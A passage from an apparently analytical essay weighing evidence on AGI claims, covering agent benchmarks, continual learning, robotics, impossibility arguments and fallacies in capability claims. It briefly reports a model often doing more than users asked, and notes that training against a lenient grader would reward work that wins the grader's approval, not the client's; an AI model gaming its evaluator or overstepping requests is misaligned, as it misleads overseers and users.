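
The index is also an awkward test of the shortfall argument because, like the grid of Morris and colleagues, it compares the machine with a different specialist on every task. An automation rate of 41.3% is probably more than any individual would manage without training, though a person could learn one of these trades. The failures show that agents cannot yet do the work of most of the specialists, but they are weaker evidence that agents have a narrower range than one ordinary person.

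### Office chores and instructions

Routine office work is closer to what most adults can do or soon learn. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a version with 657 tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. Agents work across 40 simulated applications, including email, spreadsheets and customer databases. Its headline score counts only objectives that the agent completes without breaking a business rule.

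Zapier's own *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which uses different scoring, gives the best result in each of six areas and includes models from November 2026. The top scores are 68% in both marketing and operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources. No single model leads in all six. The scores show that agents often fail at office tasks, but they don't measure how often a clerk would fail at the same tasks.

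An agent can also finish a job but need a person to supervise it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but that he had to supervise it for three hours. This is one man's experience with a model that was no longer OpenAI's best, but it illustrates that completion rates leave out supervision, since a test that checked only the playlists would have recorded a success.

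Newer models have not necessarily improved on this. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. It often did more than the user asked, and most of the feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative. User reactions are a rough measure and tend to over-represent people with complaints, but Epoch's results show a similar split between well-defined problems and tasks that include deciding what would count as a good answer.

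### Learning that lasts

People get better at a job by doing it. A new designer at Epoch would get some charts wrong, hear why, and need fewer corrections the next month. There is less evidence on whether machines can learn this way than on the quality of their finished work. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories is more than a year old, and the freelance projects and office tasks do not test whether an agent does its tenth assignment better for having done the first nine.

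The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unexplained puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra learned a great deal while playing. In one game it kept a compact record of its current level, the position of a central hub and the lengths of the mechanisms. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article from the technology consultancy Forrester, adds that the model wrote its own software libraries during play to solve games it had never seen. The model did far better in the harness that preserved its reasoning between turns. Willison notes that this run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Reusing earlier work evidently matters a lot, even within a single game.

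Forrester objects that this learning "dies with the run". The model does not carry what it learned into the next task, and today's systems do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared background as a colleague does. Forrester is hardly hostile to Astra, which it argues meets Forrester's own definition of the lowest grade of AGI. But its objection is a consultancy's judgement, not the result of a memory test. A developer could object that the notes a system saves between sessions already serve much of the same purpose.

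A direct test would be to teach an agent Epoch's chart style through a month of corrections, take away the saved examples, and see whether its charts were still better than on the first day. The failed chart suggests a problem even before the month begins, because Fable 5.1 did not pick up the style from the many examples in front of it.

### Seeing, hearing and moving

Agents still fail at some tasks that a person with the right training can do quickly. As of July 2026, the Center for AI Safety listed transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game among the jobs agents still could not do, although they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Models have improved since then, so either example may be out of date.

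Operating a computer is a simpler test of vision, since the agent has to read the screen and click in the right place. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this ability. The model also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The three tests differ in difficulty, so their scores are not directly comparable, but very few people would find the mathematics easier than the computer tasks.

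Evidence on physical skill comes mostly from simulators. In RoboDojo Sim, a general language model, trained largely on text, handles objects with a pair of simulated robot arms. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8% in Anthropic's tests, according to Hinchcliffe, who warns that skill in a simulator is not the same as a working fleet of robots. A simulator includes only the objects and accidents its designers thought of, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a machine could pass Marcus's test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

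Driverless cars have a longer record outside the laboratory. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November California nevertheless barred them from its freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway trips across the country for the second time that year, but kept its service running on city streets.

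Both records can be accurate, because a crash rate averages over millions of mostly ordinary miles, where careful, tireless driving helps a great deal. A line of patrol cars across a freeway is rare, but a driver who has never seen one still knows what it means. Waymo's cars show that a machine can be much safer than people overall and still fail in a situation that most people would handle without thinking.

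### The ten tasks of the Marcus-Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI could do by the end of 2027. As Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight, and both men agree that this would be strong evidence of generality. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks, in shortened form, are:

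1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives, including what the text only implies.
3. Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
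5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

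Marcus and Brundage say that four of these tasks need only an ordinary adult, two need an expert and four push the limits of the most proficient people. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. A single system does not have to do all ten tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges decides the outcome and may allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

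This test is harder than matching human breadth, and hardly any human could win the bet. An AI must do eight of the ten tasks to win, but only six are at the ordinary or expert level, so it must also do at least two of the four that push human limits. Forrester complains that several tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is a fair complaint if anyone treats eight out of ten as the entry requirement for AGI. A participant in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem and others, suspects that most people would find even the four tasks for ordinary adults harder than Marcus expects.

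In early September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet. The best candidate since then is translating proofs into machine-checkable form. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic reported in November that a system of roughly 1,000 agents had done this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That proof is far longer than those in most papers, but the bet requires a perfect result on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The bet is easier in one respect, because the papers may rely only on results that formal libraries already contain or that take limited extra reading.

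GPT-6 Astra has also come close to the video-game task. It used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But those games are small, turn-based grids, whereas the bet covers almost any new video game, including the real-time kind that agents failed at in July. For the discovery task, the judges would have to decide whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpoge worked on with Claude, involved "little or no human involvement". They would also have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics is a scientific discovery of the required kind.

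For the other tasks, the lack of successes may partly reflect a lack of attempts, since few people have a reason to spend $1 million testing whether an AI knows when to laugh at a film. Marcus and Brundage anticipated this and told the judges not to fail a task merely because nobody had built a system for it. Marcus reported only that he had seen no success, which does not establish that the models of September 2026 would have failed all ten tasks.

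### How fast the gaps are narrowing

The Remote Labor Index has the clearest trend. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which is about four doublings, or one every three months. Hinchcliffe cautions against projecting this forward. One more doubling would bring the score to about 83%, and a second would exceed 100%. The remaining projects may also be harder than those agents have already completed. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster between March and September.

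Models may improve at whole kinds of work more gradually than those two tests suggest. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, using over 60,000 evaluations of model output by experienced workers. It found little sign of abrupt gains in narrow groups of tasks, and mostly steady improvement across all of them. The sample includes only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, so it does not cover drawing, music or physical work.

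Lasting memory has no comparable trend. The memory improvements since GPT-5 have mainly been in keeping track of work within one task. In simulated robot tests, Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as a model from only two months earlier, but the two come from different companies, so the difference is not a rate of progress.

It is also hard to predict which jobs agents will manage next. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, and forecasters have used this pattern to predict progress from the length of the tasks a model can complete. The Center for AI Safety tried the same method on its freelance projects, but it did not work because agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken a professional many hours as on short ones, and sometimes slightly more often on the long ones.

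## Why do the gaps exist, and must they last?

The agents' failures most likely come from how developers make the models; the length of a job doesn't explain them. A model's weights stop changing when it goes on sale. The training that improves its reasoning works best where a computer can check the answers. The model also needs far more text than any person reads, and very little of its data shows how to move. Engineers are working on all four problems, and if nothing else is wrong, the gaps are temporary. But some researchers argue that present methods can never produce anything like a human mind.

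### Weights that stop changing

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop adjusting them before release, so a user can then teach the model something only by putting it in the context window or by having the surrounding software save notes. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and can follow the present moment but forms no lasting new memories.

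The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists the drawbacks: this requires training equipment, the model may forget what it knew, and every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of those checks as the main obstacle, ahead of computing time. A released model has benchmark results, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes an outside approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. Some of this gap is therefore a choice, since a developer that could update a model every night might still decide not to.

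The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, and *CLaaS* (2026) traces research on it back to 1989. Training on a new fact changes the model's weights to make the right answer more likely. But the same weights store everything else the model knows, and ordinary training does nothing to protect that knowledge.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model retains earlier facts as it learns new ones. They taught a small open model 20 invented facts, one after another, updating its weights each time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The questions required the model to use the facts as well as repeat them, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. When the researchers taught each fact by repeating one statement in two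 formats, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after learning all 20. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%.

The researchers then tested whether the old fact or the new ones needed varied examples. In each run, the model learned one fact and then ten more, and the researchers tested the model on the first fact.

| How they taught the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
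|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% correct | 47.8% correct |
| Varied examples | 7.8% correct | 44.2% correct |

How well the model retained an old fact depended on how it was taught new ones, while the method used to teach the old fact made no clear difference. This suggests that crude training on new material causes much of the forgetting. The old facts had not entirely disappeared. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, it still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than before it learned the fact. Typically 69% of the original increase remained.

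Better training examples clearly help, but the model still lost more than half of its usable knowledge after only 20 facts. O'Neill and colleagues also tried steering each update away from the weight changes made by earlier ones, but this helped little. They used models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to much larger commercial systems. Size may not help, though, since *CLaaS* cites earlier work that found worse forgetting in larger models.

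### New ways to remember

Behrouz and colleagues propose giving a model periods of "sleep". Some parts of their model change quickly and others slowly. During sleep, the model switches on unused weights in the slower parts and trains them to reproduce what the faster parts have learned, leaving the old weights unchanged. In a second phase, the model trains on practice material it generates itself. The researchers report that their experiments, including tests of continual learning, support the method. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, presents sleep as a way to reduce forgetting and keep a model's knowledge from going out of date.

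*In-Cell Learning* addresses the problem of approval instead. Its method lets a model update its weights during use without changing the released file, and the paper includes a proof that training cannot push the weights outside the permitted range. The argument has eight steps, and the last is still open.

*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports a different experiment, in which a 27-billion-weight model examined its failures on mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space. The model weakened that pattern in its own weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. The improvement lasts, but the model corrected a bad habit and did not learn new mathematics, so this is only weak evidence that a model could learn a job this way.

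Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a training method that he and Javed have worked on. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. Sutton's expertise makes the claim worth taking seriously, but he also has a company to promote, and a working agent would be better evidence.

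### Learning from notes

Most agents available today learn through context and notes, without changing their weights. *Learning on the Job* compared such an agent with a baseline agent that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. When the learning agent was told after each task only whether it had succeeded, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as the baseline. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. Notes written by one model also helped another. Part of the improvement came from remembering solutions to particular tasks, which is useful at work but falls short of learning skills that carry over to new tasks.

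*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn something general from a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables had obscure names, and some prices were in cents and others in dollars. The agent could make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scored more for using fewer, so learning the layout early helped it score higher on later questions. Halfway through, the testers renamed tables and reformatted columns, so some of what the agent had learned was no longer correct.

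A strong model could score well here without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question, and calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain would be 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its context, gained an average of 25.4% across six kinds of task. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes, and a system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained 8.6% at the highest cost of all. Agents often kept relying on early mistakes about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

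These systems date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better. But *AhaBench* (2026), a benchmark from September, found a similar weakness. Experience helped some models on later tests, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, but every model lost much of its gains from hints once the testers withdrew them. Together the three studies suggest that notes can partly substitute for learning. An agent can reuse a recorded answer fairly reliably, but it has more trouble working out which lesson to record and when that lesson is no longer true.

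### Answers that a computer can check

Developers build reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring has to be fast because there are so many attempts, and accurate because training reinforces whatever scores well, including mistakes the scorer misses. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions because software can compare a final answer with the known one, check every step of a formal proof, or run a program against a set of tests. There is no comparable check for whether a chart is clear or a client will like a new bathroom.

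This fits the failures at Epoch AI, where models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. But it does not prove the cause, because code and mathematics also have enormous amounts of written material and unusually precise instructions, and either could explain some of the difference.

The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects provides more direct evidence. It approved nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did, so if the humans were right, most of its approvals were mistakes. Training a model against that judge would reward work that clients would reject, and would probably make the model better at getting the judge's approval.

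One way around the problem is to create a score for tasks that have no correct answer. In the sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues, one version of the model, the teacher, writes some text and hides part of it. Another version tries to continue the text and earns more reward the closer it comes to the original. This works on any subject, but because it rewards resemblance to the teacher, it depends heavily on the teacher's quality. Another approach is to use the feedback that many workplaces already produce. The agents in *Learning on the Job* needed only to be told whether they had succeeded. However, this feedback arrives slowly and can mislead the agent, as when a manager accepts a poor chart because of a deadline.

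Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in about a year, even though people have to judge the projects. This is evidence against the idea that models can improve only where a computer can grade the work, although better tools account for some of the rise and skills may have carried over from programming.

### How much a model has to read

A common estimate is that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, the family that O'Neill and colleagues used, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, a rule of thumb for English, that is about 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times the 100 million in the child's estimate.

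The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Children also learn by looking, touching and being corrected, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped for the task. No 13-year-old has a model's knowledge of chemistry, case law and dozens of languages. Even so, people learn to speak without needing trillions of words.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness uses this to argue against calling today's systems AGI. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person and would have "read far less than us", yet would learn and reason much better.

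This standard is stricter than human breadth, since Bach asks for a machine that is more efficient than people. It also matters only under definitions of AGI that count efficiency, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's. A developer could reply that a model has to be trained only once, and then millions of copies can use what it learned. That is a good reply for subjects that people have written about at length, but not for one company's unwritten habits or an event too new for anyone to have written about.

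The same experiments on invented facts show that the inefficiency lies in putting facts into the weights. This took 24 examples per fact, and the model could soon no longer use most of what it had learned. When the researchers instead put one sentence stating the fact into the original model's context, it answered 91% of questions acceptably under their more lenient marking. Models can therefore learn quickly from very little in context, as GPT-6 Astra also did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but what they learn this way does not last. If developers could reliably move such lessons into the weights, as the sleep method attempts to do, they would reduce both the need for data and the memory problem. The initial training would still require a huge amount of text.

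### Few records of physical action

People wrote most of the text on the internet for their own reasons, and developers collected it afterwards. No comparable record exists of how hard to grip a wet glass. Video shows the movement but not the forces. To collect that information, somebody usually has to operate a robot in real time, one attempt at a time, and a robot that learns by trial and error breaks things. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that robotics laboratories pooled in 2023, held about a million recorded sequences of robot movement, which was large for robotics but tiny compared with the trillions of tokens available for text.

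Machines already in use can collect their own data. Waymo's driverless cars record every mile they drive. But building up that record took years and an expensive fleet, and it covers roads rather than homes. A company can collect data this way from household robots only once they are good enough for people to want them.

Simulators are cheaper, since a simulated robot can practise around the clock and break nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's results with simulated robot arms suggest that general models already have useful knowledge for such tasks. In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton and Javed nevertheless call synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be wrong somewhere, so the agent must keep correcting it. If they are right, better simulators will help a robot get started, but it will still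 need to learn on the job. The evidence that engineers are solving this problem is weaker than for the other three, though the problem doesn't matter for definitions of AGI that leave out physical skill.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

None of these problems looks permanent, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that a permanent obstacle exists. They accept that the mind is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim that nobody can find one by learning from data, because the time and data required grow impossibly fast as situations become more complex. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable.

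They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b), in which s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of ones and zeros, and n is the length of the description of a situation. The pairs come from a distribution D, which specifies how likely each pair is. For each situation, a set Bₛ contains the human-like behaviours out of the set B of all possible ones. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

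Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above that. If half of all possible behaviours were human-like, a program that got slightly more than half of the situations right would pass. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success is not negligible. The researchers call this task AI-by-Learning and make it easier than the real one, so that if it is intractable, building a human-like AI must be at least as hard.

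The proof connects it to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, each example is a string of bits with a one-bit label. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing, and the task is to decide which. Although the two cases are very different, no efficient method can reliably distinguish them under the standard assumptions of the field.

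Now suppose that somebody had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. It could solve Hirahara's problem as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the learning method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

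Every step is efficient, so the whole procedure would efficiently solve a problem that has no efficient solution. From this contradiction, Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

They conclude from this that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual use but fails under rigorous testing. They argue that building the mind one ability at a time would not help, because putting the pieces together efficiently would require solving the same intractable problem. On this view, claims that AGI is inevitable are false.

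Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D changes meaning partway through. D describes human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. This lets them feed Hirahara's strings to the learning method, but a method that learns human behaviour need not work on those strings. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

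Human behaviour follows particular patterns. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, for instance, and ordinary scenes have regularities that random dots do not. But the proof also allows "behaviour" generated by a cryptographic function designed to look random. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would show that computers cannot learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, although they learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to sort images into bright and dark ones. Because these conclusions are false, the argument must contain a mistake.

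Van Rooij and colleagues have reason to think that human behaviour is close to unrestricted, because people can handle an unlimited range of situations and, with pen and paper, can in principle carry out any computation. If so, some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the worst cases in the proof. Guerzhoy answers that people's working memory is small and that it is far from obvious they carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, a machine can learn from those steps too. If the data omit the steps, the task may become impossible merely because the machine lacks information it needs, just as nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret key they have never seen.

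A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the assumptions built into any learning method. Convolutional networks learn images quickly because their design suits the structure of pictures. Children presumably have built-in advantages too, since they learn human behaviour in a few years, largely from examples. Guerzhoy argues convincingly that the proof doesn't rule out human-like AI, but does not claim to have shown that such AI is possible.

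If the proof were sound, it would show that no method could efficiently learn human-like behaviour from examples, but it would not rule out every route to AGI. A model that trains against a proof checker gets information that Dr. Ingenia never had, and a machine could outperform people at most work without behaving like them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 therefore does not refute the theorem.

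Wu and colleagues' study, which compared models' and people's answers in psychology experiments, is more relevant. The best models tracked people's average answers much less closely than one group of people tracked another's. This supports the prediction that careful tests will reveal differences. It fits less well with the claim that such systems fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately", since the models' answers were still fairly similar to people's. No comparison of this kind could prove or disprove the theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations grow without limit and does not specify a point at which learning must fail.

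### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), but they start from physics and biology. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. AI applies mathematics to model what the human brain does.
2. The brain is a complex system.
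3. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in that way.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one with many interacting parts, whose behaviour depends on a long history and not just on its last few states. Averaging over time or space loses information that matters. Turbulence in a fluid is one of their simpler examples. They argue that even an approximate model of such a system will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. In their view, machine learning does not solve this problem, because language and behaviour keep changing, so there is no stable distribution from which to draw adequate training data.

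Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, objects most strongly to step 4. "Nobody can model a complex system" could mean that nobody knows how yet or that it can never be done. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but their evidence, a long survey of AI methods and their limits, supports only the first. They accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of model, but cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that leading scientists have ruled out a large enough advance. Experts' doubts don't prove that such an advance is impossible. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith present their claim as the same kind of impossibility but offer no comparable proof.

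Step 3 is no stronger. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, or copying how it works inside, from simulating it, or getting the same results by any method. AGI needs only simulation. It doesn't need perfect results either, because people don't achieve them. They misunderstand puns, freeze in emergencies and act on a simplified picture of the world, and they would be overwhelmed if they tried to take in everything. A machine that also worked from a partial model could still perform within the human range.

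This also weakens the point about exponential errors. Such errors ruin a long forecast made from a single starting point, which is why nobody can predict the weather months ahead. Drivers avoid this problem by watching the road and constantly correcting their course instead of forecasting the whole journey, and a machine can do the same.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if correct, would rule out more than the intractability proof does. It would exclude AGI by any mathematical method, whether or not the method learned from data. Rapaport's reply allows for a weaker claim, that statistical learning may well be insufficient by itself and that AGI might need to combine it with other methods, such as explicit reasoning about common sense. The problems with memory and learning from experience are consistent with this weaker claim, but they do not show that the missing abilities are beyond computation.

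Driverless cars are a fair test of the disagreement because Landgrebe and Smith discuss them directly. They argue that such cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, and that such proof is unattainable in traffic. Rapaport answers that the cars need only have fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some of those accidents are of new kinds. Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars meet that standard, although nobody has proved how traffic behaves. The driverless cars that drove into a freeway closure in 2026 failed in a way that Landgrebe and Smith would expect, since unfamiliar situations keep arising in a complex world. Such failures are a reason to doubt that the cars can yet drive everywhere a person can, but not evidence that no car ever will.

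## By what criteria is a capability claim judged overstated, wishful or fraudulent?

The arguments that AGI is impossible are too weak to justify rejecting an announcement of it unread, so people have to judge each announcement on its evidence. They have to ask separately whether the evidence supports the claim and what the person who made it knew and intended.

An overstated claim goes further than its evidence, whatever its maker was thinking. It is wishful if the maker sincerely believes it. It is fraudulent if the maker knows that it is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, and makes it to gain money or some other advantage. (Courts use more detailed tests of fraud, which vary with the law in question.)

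An overstated claim can still turn out to be true. Suppose a company tests its robot in two kitchens, then announces in January that the robot can cook in any kitchen. If independent testers confirm this in June, the company was right, but it did not have good grounds for the claim in January. Careful researchers can also report a well-supported result that later proves wrong.

A false claim can be sincere. An engineer who watches an agent finish twenty tasks in a row may conclude that it can do the whole job, without knowing that a colleague chose those tasks because an earlier version had completed them.

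A true statement can also mislead. By 2021 machines had outscored people on tests with names such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and journalists had written headlines saying that computers were overtaking people at reading. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objects that these tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities in their names, and that machines could score well on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Someone who knew this could still deceive investors with an accurate score by presenting it as proof that a machine reads better than people do.

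Outsiders can often judge the evidence for a claim from published results. They usually need private material to judge intent, such as emails, testimony or test results that a company withheld. A lack of support therefore shows only that a claim is overstated.

Some claims fall between sincerity and deceit. A study summarised in STS Italia's *Panel 11* (2025) includes two young start-ups, in AI and cryptocurrency, whose founders often changed their story to find one that suited both their product and the market investors wanted. The study calls start-ups' speculative financial models "weakly held beliefs". Such a founder may not be lying, but is close to reckless if they never check whether the latest version is true.

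### How researchers fool themselves

*Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) is the classic account of self-deception in the field. Programmers can name the parts of a program whatever they like, because the names don't affect what it does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers chose names for the abilities they hoped to produce, which he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. By using that name, the researcher assumes what he still has to prove, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

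The same paper mocks researchers who treat listing the faults in a program's first version as equivalent to having written the second. According to a summary by Ireson-Paine, this discourages further research, and McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself. McDermott ends the paper by calling most AI workers responsible people who know the pitfalls of a difficult field. He criticized wishful claims but did not accuse his colleagues of fraud.

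Hopeful names are still common. Behrouz and colleagues call part of their training method "sleep", and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition, which covers any system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That ability is impressive, but people expect an intern to learn the job over a summer, and the definition doesn't require the system to learn anything. McDermott's remedy works well here, because replacing "intern" with G0034 leaves the reader with only the definition.

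Wishful mnemonics are one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfident predictions about AI. Her examples include an IBM executive's boast that its Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Mitchell thinks such words influence experts as well as the public, though defenders call them harmless shorthand. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a workshop report covering her talk on the subject, adds that the analogy with reading is natural enough, but that it is a mistake to believe, without checking, that the program's activity closely resembles what a human reader does.

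Another fallacy is to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance in narrow AI brings AGI closer. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step in an AI revolution. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell also applies the criticism to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. A forum reply with the same title as her paper, *Why AI is harder than we think*, objects that GPT-3 did look like a step towards general intelligence because it could pick up tasks from a few examples. The progress of language models since then favours the reply. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the fallacy is real and compares it to the planning fallacy, since researchers expect progress to continue at the same rate when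 they should expect diminishing returns.

People also assume that the tasks they find easy or hard are equally easy or hard for machines. Researchers at DeepMind described the board game Go as one of the most challenging domains, but Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which families play for fun, was much harder for AI. Mitchell attributes this assumption to people being largely unaware of how complex their effortless thinking is. The same assumption makes a machine's proof of a famous theorem sound like evidence that it can design a clear chart. It can mislead sceptics too, because work that looks too hard for a machine may suit one well.

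The remaining fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who reasoned that hardware engineers would eventually close the gap between the brain's trillions of connections and the billions in the largest networks of the time. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought also depends on the body and emotions. This criticism is the most debatable of the four, because models without bodies have since done research-level mathematics, but counting connections is still a poor way to estimate how close a machine is to human breadth.

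### Nine checks

The following questions apply to any announcement of AGI or another broad ability. Several come from the requirements Burnell and colleagues set for their own tests.

1. Did the company define AGI and state a threshold before testing? A company fails this check if its definition first appears alongside the result, or if it gives a number without a scale. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes systems as seeming closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, but gives no way to measure the distance.
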